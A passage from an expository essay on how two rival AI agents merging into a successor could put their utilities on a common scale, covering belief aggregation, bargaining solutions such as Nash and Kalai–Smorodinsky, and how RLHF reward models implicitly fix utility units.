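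The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. Critch notes that a successor that maximizes one player's utility and ignores the other's is also Pareto-optimal, though nobody would expect two nations to agree on it. He lists choosing the weights among the remaining problems, along with determining what each party would get without an agreement.

Each agent can still use the gap in value between its own favourite plan and the other's as its unit. Each calculates this gap using its own beliefs, so they don't need shared probabilities. In the example, A's favourite plan is to bring about P whether or not there is water, and B's is always to bring about Q. The gaps are 10 for A and 8 for B, as before, and the successor still carries out the bet.

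But a dishonest agent can exploit the weights. Critch warns that players may have reason to misreport their beliefs. In the bet, suppose A claims to be undecided about the water. If the successor finds water, A's weight is 0.5 to B's 0.2, and the successor chooses P. If it doesn't, A's weight is 0.5 to B's 0.8, and the successor chooses the compromise, which beats Q by 9.1 to 8. A actually thinks the chance of water is 0.8, so it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 from lying and only 8 from honesty. By its own beliefs, B expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6, less than the 7 it would get if the successor always chose the compromise.

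### Restricting unanimity

Several economists have instead given the group a single belief, so they have to decide which unanimous preferences the group may override. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler required the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the members agree on the probabilities of each option's consequences. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted sum of theirs.

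This leaves both sets of weights open. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, fixes them by combining the 2004 approach with Dhillon and Mertens's work on the range rule. The group takes the plain average of the members' beliefs and adds up their range-normalized utilities. His main new condition applies when the group is indifferent between two options and a member who previously had no preferences at all comes to prefer one. The group must then prefer it too, but only if the member's new beliefs and the group's old ones assign the same probabilities to each option's outcomes. Without the condition that the group treats all members alike, each member has one weight for its beliefs and another for its utilities. Rivals of unequal power could use this version, since a more powerful agent doesn't necessarily have more accurate beliefs.

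Brandl's rule takes the range over outcomes, so A's and B's beliefs don't affect the unit. His theorem requires at least three agents, but A and B could adopt the rule anyway. The successor would then put the probability of water at one half and choose the compromise. Each agent would get 7, though A expected 8 from the bet and B expected 8.4.

Averaging beliefs also goes wrong when the group learns something. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with an example adapted from the 2004 paper, in which two gentlemen are considering a duel. There are three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first man gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. They then learn that nobody has a better weapon. The group's average beliefs were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so by Bayes'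 rule it should now be 83 percent sure that the first man is stronger. But if the two men update first and the group averages afterwards, the figure is 72 percent. The difference changes the group's decision, because the duel has a positive expected value for the group at 83 percent and a negative one at 72 percent.

A group like this cannot stick to its plans, and someone could exploit it with a series of bets. Dietrich proves that, given a weak form of unanimity and continuity, a group must average its members' utilities as before but take a geometric average of their beliefs to avoid this. For two members who count equally, this average is the square root of the product of their probabilities, rescaled so the results add up to one.

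The reason is that ruling out one possibility doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the others. The first man thinks he is 17 times as likely to be the stronger as his opponent is, and the second man thinks the two equally likely. The news about the weapon changes neither ratio. The group's ratio is the geometric average of 17 and 1, about 4.1, so it doesn't change either. With ordinary averages of the probabilities, the group's ratio falls from 5 to 2.6.

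Dietrich requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members assign the same probability to every event. Before they hear the news, both gentlemen want to fight, but the group overrules them. His theorem also doesn't determine the weights on utilities, so A and B would still need a way to normalize theirs.

Geometric averages can also depend on irrelevant details, such as how finely the possibilities are divided. A and B's geometric average for water is one half. Suppose they split water into fresh and salt water, and A thinks that any water is 90 percent likely to be fresh, while B thinks it is 10 percent likely. A's probabilities for fresh water, salt water and no water are 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2, and B's are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.8. The geometric averages are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.4 before rescaling, so the probability of water drops to 37.5 percent. The ordinary average stays at one half.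 Dietrich acknowledges this advantage of ordinary averages, but thinks that in practice people also revise their own beliefs when somebody points out new possibilities, so neither method is fully stable.

In a 2019 paper, Yves Sprumont kept unanimity but weakened the requirement that the group maximize expected utility. Peitler and Schlag explain that under his approach the group's preferences depend on a reference set of relevant outcomes, which someone has to specify from outside. Their warning about planners who tailor the set applies here too. Critch and Russell's successor also respects unanimity without having a single belief and a single fixed utility function. For merging rivals, weakening expected utility maximization seems better than weakening unanimity, because they can build a successor that keeps two sets of beliefs and don't need it to resemble an ordinary individual.

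### Would they still disagree after sharing their evidence?

The agents gain from betting only if they still disagree after discussion. Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to revise its own beliefs any further. Critch calls this unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has observed things she hasn't. She should then treat his beliefs as evidence.

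Suppose A and B both started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance of water. A then saw something four times as likely if there is water, and B independently saw something four times as likely if there isn't, so A now puts the chance at 80 percent and B at 20 percent. If they share what they saw, the two observations cancel, and both return to 50 percent. The bet is then worth 5 to A and 6 to B, and both prefer the compromise. Judged by their combined evidence, agreeing to the bet before they talked would have been worse for both of them than the compromise.

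Averaging the agents' beliefs does not pool their evidence. Suppose both start at even odds that there is water, and each independently sees signs that are four times as likely if there is. Each then believes there is water with 80 percent probability, so any average of their beliefs is also 80 percent. Their combined evidence favours water by 16 to 1, which makes the probability 94 percent.

Agents with the same prior (their probabilities before seeing any evidence) will agree once they have seen the same evidence and updated on it correctly. They can then use fixed weights, and both will calculate the same variance or average range for a given utility function. Agents with different priors may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Two AIs with different designs may well have different priors, and no evidence could show which prior was right. They could adopt a common prior just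 for measuring the scale, if they could agree on one.

Rivals may also be unwilling to share information. Critch suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in exchange for information from Bob that would help her choose a better policy for the successor. He also considers having each player state its beliefs as a function of the other's and looking for a pair of beliefs that fits both statements, but there may be several such pairs. Either way, Alice has to trust that Bob is reporting what he really saw. If they can check each other's evidence, they should pool it before they set the scale, and let the weights shift only over the disagreements that remain.

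## Can trade or bargaining set the exchange rate instead?

The rules so far compute each agent's unit of utility from its own preferences. Currency exchange rates instead come from what people will give up for each currency. A and B could similarly find something they both want, such as money, and count one unit of it as equally valuable to each.

### The value of a dollar

In a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested scaling moral theories so that one more dollar has the same value under each. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 0.01 to A and 0.002 to B. The rule multiplies B's utilities by five, which makes P worth 10 to B and Q worth 50. At weights of 60–40, P scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 and Q scores 0.4 × 50 = 20, so the successor brings about Q. B's preferred outcome wins because B cares little about money compared with Q.

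Christiano liked the rule because extremely remote possibilities don't affect it, whereas they can affect the range rule. Armstrong replied that the value of one dollar depends only on the theory's present situation, so two nearly identical utility functions could get very different weights. Christiano answered that most real decisions are about small changes anyway. He added that returns to money diminish, which ties the value of one dollar to the value of many.

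Christiano then found a mistake in his reasoning. He had assumed that a theory would lose weight as it became better off, but under his rule it gains weight. For example, if a theory's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on it, another dollar is worth more to it when it has less. The rule then shrinks its utilities more, so it gets even less next time. Christiano concluded that the theory would end up with nothing. He still thought the rule was sensible for working out what someone values, but not for moral uncertainty.

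If a theory with logarithmic utility receives x dollars, another dollar is worth 1/x to it, so the rule multiplies its logarithm by x. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs have logarithmic utilities and hold 60 and 40 tonnes of metal. Their successor would maximize 60 × log(paperclips) + 40 × log(thumbtacks), and would split the metal 60–40. If they held 99 tonnes and 1 tonne, it would split the metal 99–1. The rule preserves the starting division, so a theory that has lost its share never regains it.

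Rivals might not mind, because their holdings reflect their power. But if they also apply weights of 60–40, they count that power twice. The successor would divide the metal in the ratio 60 × 60 to 40 × 40, or about 69–31.

One way to avoid this is to measure everyone's gain at the same level of wealth. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, use the poverty line, where they give everyone the same utility and the same gain from a little extra consumption. They object to the zero-one rule because of how it treats people who differ in their dislike of risk. If the rule puts the poverty line at 1 and destitution at 0, a cautious person just below the line can gain less from an extra pound than a bolder person just above it, so a planner would help the one who isn't poor. Under their own rule, anyone below the line gains more from an extra pound than anyone above it, as long as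 everyone dislikes risk.

Suppose one AI's utility is the logarithm of its tonnes of metal and the other's is −1 divided by its tonnes, which makes the other more cautious. If the line is at one tonne, both functions already have the same slope there, so neither needs rescaling. The successor then splits two tonnes equally. If there are eight tonnes, it gives 5.6 to the bolder AI and 2.4 to the cautious one, and if there are less than two, it gives the cautious one most of the metal. The split doesn't depend on what each AI held before the merger, but it does depend on the line. If the line is at ten tonnes, the bolder AI gets only 2.8 of the eight. Governments have some basis for deciding what counts as poverty, but nobody could say what poverty means for a paperclip maker, so two AIs would have to argue about where to put the line.

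### Agents that want different things

Fleurbaey and Zuber assume that everyone wants the one good in their model. If B had no use for money, the price rule would divide by zero, and if B had almost no use for it, the rule would make B's utilities enormous. Christiano suggested replacing the dollar with a broad basket, such as a small sliver of everything you own. He was not very worried about giving a high weight to a theory that places no value on the basket, since acting on it would probably not take any of your resources. That reasoning doesn't cover B, which may not want money or metal but does want Q, and the successor can't bring about both P and Q.

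The comparison also depends on which goods are in the basket. Economists often measure the benefit to consumers by total consumer surplus, which converts each person's utility into amounts of one good that serves as money. Peitler and Schlag prove that the result depends on which good that is. In an example with the preferences from their proof, Ann values a loaf of bread as much as three bottles of wine, and Bob values a bottle of wine as much as two loaves. A planner can give Ann one loaf or give Bob two bottles. Ann's gain is larger when measured in wine (3 bottles against 2), but Bob's is larger when measured in bread (4 loaves against 1).

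Armstrong extended the idea of a price to most of the older rules in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*. For each rule he describes two situations and asks how much of its utility an agent would pay to move from one to the other:

- Range: from a world run by a nemesis, which minimizes the agent's utility, to a world run by the agent.
- Max minus mean: from a random choice to the agent's own choice.
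- Mean minus min: from the nemesis to a random choice.
- Mean absolute difference: from the worse to the better of two outcomes drawn at random, on average.

Variance doesn't fit this pattern, because it depends on the squares of the utilities. A commenter asked what it means to pay utility. Another replied that the agent accepts a loss in some other area of life to gain influence in this one. A and B are handing over everything to their successor, so they have no other area in which to accept a loss. Even if they did, each would measure its loss in its own utility, and we still wouldn't know how to compare the losses.

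Even without a common good, A and B can trade probabilities. A can accept a lower chance of P if B accepts a lower chance of Q, and each can judge the exchange by its own preferences.

### Two bargaining solutions

A bargaining problem consists of the utility pairs that the agents could achieve together and the disagreement point, which is the pair they get if they don't agree. In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the pair with the largest product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later adapted this rule to moral theories.

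In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution for two agents. Each agent's largest possible gain is the most it could gain from any option that leaves neither agent worse off than without agreement. The solution is the Pareto-optimal pair of utilities that gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gains.

Suppose A and B get R if they don't agree, and they can use lotteries. If P has probability p and Q has probability 1 − p, A expects 10p and B expects 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p. Nash's product, 10p × (10 − 8p), is largest when p is 0.625, which gives A 6.25 and B 5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. That maximum is 10 for both agents, so 10p must equal 10 − 8p. Then p is about 0.556, and each agent gets about 5.56.

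Neither solution depends on the units. For Nash's product, the reason is the same as with moral theories. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, multiplying B's utilities by ten multiplies both B's gain and B's largest possible gain by ten, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The result is Pareto-optimal.
- Changing an agent's unit or zero point doesn't change the result.
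- If the problem is symmetric between the agents, they get equal gains.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen doesn't change the result, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

In the example, the proof works as follows. Dividing A's utilities by 6.25 and B's by 5 makes the lottery with p = 0.625 worth 1 to each agent. It also puts P at (1.6, 0.4), Q at (0, 2) and R at (0, 0). All three lie in a larger triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The larger triangle is symmetric, so its solution must be (1, 1). That point also lies in the smaller triangle, so removing the extra options can't change the solution.

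Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with a requirement that an agent not end up worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose the successor could also produce an outcome worth 12.5 to A and 0 to B, the corner at (2, 0). Nash's solution doesn't change. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, A's largest possible gain rises from 10 to 12.5, and the result moves from 5.56 each to 6.25 for A and 5 for B. B loses 0.56 because of an outcome that the agents don't choose. Whether this is fair depends on whether A's unused opportunities should strengthen its claim.

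### A scale that comes out of the bargain

The agents can read a common scale off Nash's solution. Let A's gain be 6.25 and B's be 5, and imagine moving a small way towards another option. If A's gain changes by a small amount x and B's by a small amount y, the product changes by a proportion of about

x/6.25 + y/5

If any option made this sum positive, mixing a small chance of it into Nash's solution would give a larger product, which is impossible because Nash's solution has the largest product. So Nash's solution also maximizes the weighted sum A/6.25 + B/5, in which each agent's weight is the reciprocal of its gain. Multiplying B's utilities by ten multiplies its gain by ten and so divides its weight by ten. These weights give the agents a common scale, but the agents can calculate them only after finding the bargain.

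Christiano reached the same conclusion in a different way. He first proposed that each theory's unit be the gap between its favourite policy and the policy actually chosen, with the policy and the units determined together. After finding that he had been mistaken about the effect of a theory's weight, he noted that the method would work if the unit were instead the gap between the chosen policy and a default, as in Nash's solution. He found this version less appealing.

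In 1969 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to find the exchange rate by trial. We choose a rate and suppose that the agents could transfer utility to each other at that rate, like money. We then find the largest total and split the gains fairly, which for two agents means equally. The rate is right if the agents can reach that split without any transfer. On the original numbers, the largest total is 12, from P, so each agent should get 6. But a lottery that gives A 6 gives B only 5.2, so the rate is wrong. If we multiply B's numbers by 1.25, P and Q both total 12.5, so each agent should get 6.25. The lottery with p = 0.625 achieves this, since it gives A 6.25 and B 5, which is 6.25 on the new scale. With two agents, Shapley's method always leads to Nash's solution.

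The mathematician Scott Garrabrant made a further case for the product in 2022. In his argument, you don't know which agent you will be. A utilitarian maximizes your average utility over the agents you might be, which requires the probability of being each one. An egalitarian maximizes the utility of the worst-off agent, which requires a zero point for each. Both also need units, and Garrabrant had no idea how to find those directly. But he showed that, given the probabilities and the zero points, some choice of units makes both recommend the same option, the one with the largest product.

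In the example, with even odds and R as zero, the units are 6.25 for A and 5 for B, and the lottery gives each agent 1. P and Q each average 1 across the two agents, so no option is better than the lottery for the utilitarian. No option gives both agents more than 1, so none is better for the egalitarian either. If the odds are 60–40, they become exponents, as credences do in the bargaining approach to moral uncertainty, and P again gets a probability of 75 percent.

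Garrabrant's argument should appeal to someone torn between the two ideals. A and B hold neither ideal, so they would accept the result only if they accepted the zero points.

### A chance of victory is not a weight

Alexander's 60–40 mix came from a 60 percent chance of winning a war. Taken literally, that number can be used without a common scale. A lottery with a 60 percent chance of P and a 40 percent chance of Q is worth 6 to A and 5.2 to B, and each agent can use its own preferences to compare the lottery with war.

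A real war would also destroy things. Suppose conflict leads to P with a probability of 48 percent, to Q with 32 percent and to the ruinous R with 20 percent. A then expects 4.8 from conflict, and B expects 0.48 × 2 + 0.32 × 10 = 4.16. Both agents prefer a lottery between P and Q to conflict if the probability of P is between 48 and 73 percent. With conflict as the disagreement point, Nash's solution sets that probability at 60.5 percent, which gives A 6.05 and B 5.16.

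The extra half a point for A comes from the chance of ruin. Compared with a war that destroys nothing, the 20 percent chance of R lowers A's expected utility by 1.2, which is 12 percent of the gap between its utilities for P and Q. It lowers B's by 1.04, or 13 percent of B's gap. B gets slightly less because it loses a larger share of its gap.

If the agents instead use 60 and 40 as weights on normalized utilities, P scores 0.68 to Q's 0.4 under the range rule over all four outcomes, and 1.41 to 1.04 under variance normalization. The successor then brings about P for certain. B gets 2, which is less than half of what it would expect from war, so it would refuse the merger.

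Oesterheld makes the same objection to range normalization in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. In his example, a millionaire and a beggar want different things. If their range-normalized utilities count equally, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. Oesterheld also argues that an agent that cares above all about a rarely attainable state has no reason to merge with one that sorts states into two classes, because the range rule favours two-class agents.

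A weighted sum leads to these extremes because the trade-off between P and Q is a straight line, and the sum is highest at one end of it, as the graph in the first section shows. If A's weight on the original numbers rises from 44 to 45 percent, the successor switches from Q to P, and B's utility drops from 10 to 2. If the agents instead use the weights as exponents in Nash's product, with R as the disagreement point, the product is highest when the probability of P is 1.25 times A's weight, capped at 1. The same change in A's weight then raises the probability of P from 55 to about 56 percent.

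The agents should not use 60 and 40 as exponents when war is the disagreement point. The odds of victory already determine what each agent would get from war, so using them as exponents would count them twice and raise the probability of P from 60.5 to 63 percent.

A weighted sum works much better if there is a compromise worth 7 to each agent, as in the section on reference sets. With war as the disagreement point, Nash's solution is then the compromise, with gains of 2.2 for A and 2.84 for B. The reciprocals of these gains are in the ratio 56 to 44. With those weights the compromise scores 7, P scores 6.5 and Q scores 4.4, so a successor that maximizes the sum chooses the compromise without any lottery. It would do the same with any weight for A between 30 and 62.5 percent. The more such compromises there are, the less harm a small error in the weights does.

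### What happens without an agreement

The solutions don't need a common unit of utility, but they do need a disagreement point. In the last example, the disagreement point was war, and both agents knew the odds. If each overestimates its own chances, there may be no room for a deal. Suppose each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning if the war isn't ruinous. A still expects a utility of 4.8 from war, but B now expects 5.44, so B will accept a probability of P no higher than 57 percent. They can still agree on a probability between 48 and 57 percent. If each puts its own chances at 70 percent, A insists on at least 56 percent and B on at most 49 percent, so no lottery satisfies both.

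Threats are a bigger problem. Suppose A has the device from the section on reference sets, which leaves A at 0 and B at −40, and the agents treat its use as the disagreement point. B's gain from any lottery is now 50 − 8p. Nash's product, 10p × (50 − 8p), is largest at p = 1, so A gets P for certain. B ends up with 2, which counts as a gain of 42. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is less favorable to A but still gives P a probability of 86 percent. Bargaining rewards A for being able to harm B if avoiding that harm counts as a gain from agreement.

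A and B could instead use the outcome of each pursuing its own goals as the disagreement point. A would not use the device then, because fighting normally is worth more to it than 0. They could also use a random draw that picks one agent to decide everything. Since the trade-off is a straight line, no option is better than this draw for both agents. They would have nothing to bargain over, so a 60–40 draw would become the agreement.

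Gonczarowski and Segev need no disagreement point to set their scale. Their units of 10 for A and 8 for B are in the same ratio as 6.25 to 5, so Nash's bargain with R as the disagreement point gives the same scale. But P and Q tie on that scale, so the agents still need a disagreement point to pick one of the lotteries between P and Q.

### Why the successor shouldn't bargain

Suppose the agents build a successor that chooses by Nash's solution. It strictly prefers the lottery with p = 0.625 to getting either P or Q for certain. The lottery is a mixture of P and Q, so by independence, preferring it to P requires the successor to prefer Q to P, and preferring it to Q requires the successor to prefer P to Q. No agent that maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. Peitler and Schlag prove that this conflict arises for both bargaining solutions, and their proof works for any Pareto-optimal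 solution that treats the agents alike in symmetric problems.

If the successor draws lots and gets P, it prefers a new lottery to P, so it would keep drawing. This is why Peitler and Schlag recommend their menu rule for bargaining instead. The rule adds up the agents' gains, each taken as a fraction of the largest gain that agent could get, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky make those fractions equal. With war as the disagreement point, the lottery at 48 percent gives A none of its possible gain and B all of its own, for a total of 1. The total is also 1 for the lottery at 73 percent, which gives A all and B none, and for every lottery in between. The rule is coherent, but on a straight trade-off it gives the same score to a fair deal and to one in which a single agent takes the whole gain.

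A and B can avoid the problem by bargaining once, before they build anything. They agree on the probability, draw lots in front of each other, and give the successor a fixed utility function determined by the result. The successor is then an ordinary expected utility maximizer, and only the agreement between A and B breaks the rules of expected utility. The agent that loses the draw will want to back out, so A and B must make the draw binding.

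### Arguing about the rule

Since a choice of unit amounts to a choice of weight, relying on a normalization only passes the buck, as Oesterheld points out. If A and B argue about which rule to use, they are still arguing about P and Q. At equal weights, the rules lead to these results:

| Rule | Probability of P | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range over all four outcomes | 100% | 10 | 2 |
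| Variance over all four outcomes | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Nash, if no agreement means R | 62.5% | 6.25 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, if no agreement means R | 55.6% | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, if no agreement means war | 60.5% | 6.05 | 5.16 |
| War | – | 4.8 | 4.16 |

A will argue for the range rule and B for the variance rule, and each could cite respectable principles. But each would rather fight than accept the other's rule, so neither can get its first choice.

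The two bargaining solutions differ if no agreement means R, but they give the same result if it means war. This is because the options that are better than war for both agents form a symmetric triangle once each agent's gains are divided by its largest possible gain. Any Pareto-optimal rule that doesn't depend on units, treats the agents alike and uses only these options must select the middle of the triangle's long side. So when the trade-off is a straight line and both agents know what war would bring, they have less reason to argue about the bargaining rule and will argue about the odds of war instead.

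Agents can also agree on a rule before they know which one it will favour. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each get control of a distant cake machine. They don't yet know whether it makes strawberry or vanilla cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each will be able to send some cake to itself, or 20 percent more to the other. Suppose the flavours are equally likely, and a portion of the less-liked flavour is worth 1 to each agent. What each can expect in advance depends on the plan:

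- Each keeps its own cake: 1.5, the average of 2 and 1.
- They wait to learn the flavour, then change the scale so that neither has a stronger claim to the cake: 1.8, because each sends 1.2 portions to the other.
- They fix equal weights now and keep to them: 2.2, because all the cake goes to whichever agent likes it better.

The last plan is best before the agents learn the flavour, but if the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 ends up with nothing and would have done better alone. So the agents need to commit to the plan before they find out. Rivals planning a merger usually know a good deal about their relative strength, and the stronger one has little reason to act as if it didn't. They could still use this approach for matters that neither can foresee.

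### Cooperation without communication

Oesterheld mainly considers agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can never interact. If they reason in similar ways, an agent that decides to promote the others' goals as well as its own has evidence that the others will do the same, and each may do better than if all had been selfish. Because these agents can't bargain, each has to work out alone which weighted sum of their utilities they should all maximize.

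If an agent gives its own goals extra weight, the others probably will too. Suppose each agent can either take a benefit for itself or give a slightly larger one to another. If they all favour themselves, they all miss out on the larger benefits. Choosing a normalization because it suits you has the same problem. Agents that would lose from the range rule have no reason to adopt it, so an agent that adopts it because it stands to gain learns little about what they will do.

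Oesterheld proposes that the compromise should give every agent the same expected gain, perhaps adjusted for the resources it contributes. He also considers variance normalization promising, because of Cotton-Barratt's result about equal voting power. But sometimes no weights give everyone a gain. In another cake example, three players own two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes between them, and their utilities are proportional to how much they eat. Some division of the cakes would make all three better off, but maximizing a weighted sum gives each flavour to the player for whom it counts most. At least one player therefore gets no cake, unless the weights make two players tie for a flavour, and then the sum doesn't determine how to divide it between them. This is the straight-line problem again, and players who can't talk to each other can't settle it with a lottery that all of them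 witness.

Requiring equal gains still means comparing the agents' utilities, as Oesterheld admits, but he argues that a mistake in this comparison does less harm than a mistake in an unweighted sum. The example of A and B supports his argument. With the original numbers, their gains over war are equal when the probability of P is about 59 percent. If B's numbers are ten times larger, the gains are equal at about 70 percent. Both probabilities lie between 48 and 73 percent, so either way each agent does better than it would by fighting. When the successor maximized an unweighted sum, the same change of scale switched its choice from P to Q.

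## How have AI systems been made to combine objectives on different scales?

A developer who trains one system on several people's judgments, or on several moral theories, also has to add up numbers in unrelated units. Like A and B's successor, the resulting system pursues a single combined objective, but no rivals merge to create it. The developer picks the scale, and the people whose judgments go into the system don't negotiate over it or hand anything over, so a rule that some of them would reject in a bargain can still be used. Desai and colleagues built a frozen-lake agent that served two principals, but both were simulated.

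### Moral theories as reward functions

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simulated agents that divided their credence among moral theories. The agents faced trolley problems on small grids, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless the agent intervenes in a way that harms someone else. Each theory had its own reward function. For example, a utilitarian function penalized deaths, and a deontological one penalized harm that the agent itself caused.

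In Nash voting, each theory had a limited budget of votes for the agent's actions, and its votes counted in proportion to its credence. The theories' voting strategies were learned by trial and error, so nobody had to compare their rewards. But when there was only one decision, the theory with more credence could always outvote the other, however many lives were at stake. The agent also failed to choose compromises.

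The other method, variance voting, rescaled each theory's values to the same variance before adding them. The agent then took account of the number of people on the track. However, a theory's estimate of an action's value depends on how the agent will act afterwards. The standard learning algorithm estimates values as if the agent will follow that theory alone from then on, an error known as the illusion of control. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided it by estimating values under the policy the agent would actually follow.

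*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses each person's ranking of every policy the system could follow, instead of comparing rewards between people. A policy's score for a person is the share of all policies that it beats in that person's ranking. The developer can then apply a voting rule, or choose the policy whose lowest score among the people is as high as possible.

For A and B, the policies are the lotteries over P, Q and R. Choosing P for certain is the best policy for A, but for B it beats only 20 percent of the lotteries. The lower of the two agents' scores is highest when P has a probability of 53 percent and Q has 47 percent. That policy beats 78 percent of the lotteries for each agent.

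If we list P′ as a separate outcome, the combined probability of P and P′ rises to 68 percent. More of the possible lotteries are now good for A, so A needs a higher combined probability to beat the same share of them. The copy therefore helps A here, although it hurt A under variance normalization. The method removes the choice of unit but makes the result depend on how we count policies.

### The unit inside a reward model

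Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of preferring x to y = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of x − utility of y))

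If the two utilities are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either response. With a gap of 1, she chooses the better response 73 percent of the time, and with a gap of 2, she chooses it 88 percent of the time.

These choices seem to fix a unit, which choices among gambles could not do. If all of someone's utilities doubled, her choices would become measurably more consistent. But the unit is the size of her random errors. Suppose A chooses P over Q 73 percent of the time and B chooses Q over P 88 percent of the time. The formula gives A a utility gap of 1 and B a gap of 2, so an unweighted sum favours Q. But if B's errors are half as large as A's, B's gap could also be 1. The formula rules this out only by assuming that everyone's errors are the same size.

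An agent that maximizes expected utility without error would always choose its favourite, so the formula would make the gap infinite. Two such agents couldn't use this unit to merge their objectives.

### What happens when developers pool the answers

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that everyone's errors are the same size and, citing Harsanyi's theorem, aims for the average of people's utilities. It shows that standard training misses this average because it fits a single utility function to everybody's answers.

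Suppose 70 percent of people prefer one response by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30 percent prefer a second response by 4. The second response has the higher average utility, since 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 is more than 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. But people choose the first in 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. If the minority's gap were 40, the first would still win 51.2 percent of the time.

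Aouad and colleagues derive exactly how pooling weights people when each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and the feature differences between compared responses follow a bell curve. The pooled model then ranks responses by a weighted average of everyone's utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is the probability that she chooses the first response. Her weight is close to zero if her choices are nearly certain.

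Aouad and colleagues overstate what their formula implies when they conclude that, in the limit, the pooled model ignores the people with the strongest preferences. A person's contribution to the pooled model is her weight multiplied by her typical gap between responses (the standard deviation of the gaps). Her weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of her preferences, so her contribution doesn't vanish. It is 0.21 for a typical gap of 1, 0.34 for 3 and 0.39 for 10, and it never exceeds 0.40.

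Pooling therefore gives each decisive person's utilities almost the same spread over the comparisons. This amounts to unintended variance normalization, with the training comparisons as the reference set. Someone who wants everyone to have an equal say might welcome this result, which Aouad and colleagues regard as a bias.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, uses only the majority choice in each comparison and finds the utility function that agrees with these majorities as often as possible. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, people split evenly between two responses with equal average utility, and any gap gives the response with the higher average a majority. The 70–30 example isn't symmetric, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake there as standard training.

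Aouad and colleagues also tested the estimator on simulated people modelled on real users, without assuming symmetry. It reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees, and the rate of disagreement with the population's preferences from 12 to 8 percent. The estimator recovered the average more accurately, but that is no reason to think that people's random errors are a fair unit for computing an average.

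### Reward models as voting rules

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this kind of training as voting. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. If people answer without error, the model in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of alternatives that person likes less.

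The gap between two responses then depends on how many others a person ranks between them. Suppose half the people rank outcomes as A does and half as B does, and count ties as half a win. With outcomes P, Q and R, P scores 0.67 and Q scores 0.58. Now add an outcome S that is worth 0 to A and 5 to B. The people who agree with B rank S between Q and P, which widens the gap between Q and P in their scores and produces an overall tie. If we add a copy of S, Q wins by 0.65 to 0.60.

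Chatbots often produce near-copies by giving the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers can often find and merge exact copies, but that near-copies are harder to deal with. The number of versions of an answer may reflect how the developers sampled responses more than what people want.

Many developers also record only the majority's choice for each pair. The reward model then ranks responses by how many pairs they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. If 60 people rank outcomes as A does and 40 as B does, P beats both Q and R and comes first, however strongly B's supporters feel about Q.

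The reward also has to share a scale with a second objective. To keep the chatbot from changing too much, developers penalize it for departing from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the chatbot's new probability for a response is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is a number the developers choose. If two responses differ in reward by 0.5, training multiplies the odds between them by 1.6 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 10. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so an arbitrary unit can determine how far the chatbot moves towards the favoured response.

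### Estimating each person's preferences separately

Developers could instead estimate each person's preferences and then decide how to combine them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) do this with real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They fit the Bradley–Terry formula to each person's answers, which gives each person a list of weights on the features of the options. The combined objective is a weighted sum of these lists.

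Like Aouad and colleagues, they cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using a sum, and the unit again comes from how consistently each person answers. The unit also depends on a statistical penalty that keeps the estimated weights from growing too large. Without it, someone who never contradicted herself could get infinite weights. The penalty matters less as answers accumulate, so if two people are equally consistent, the one who answers more questions will tend to have more influence.

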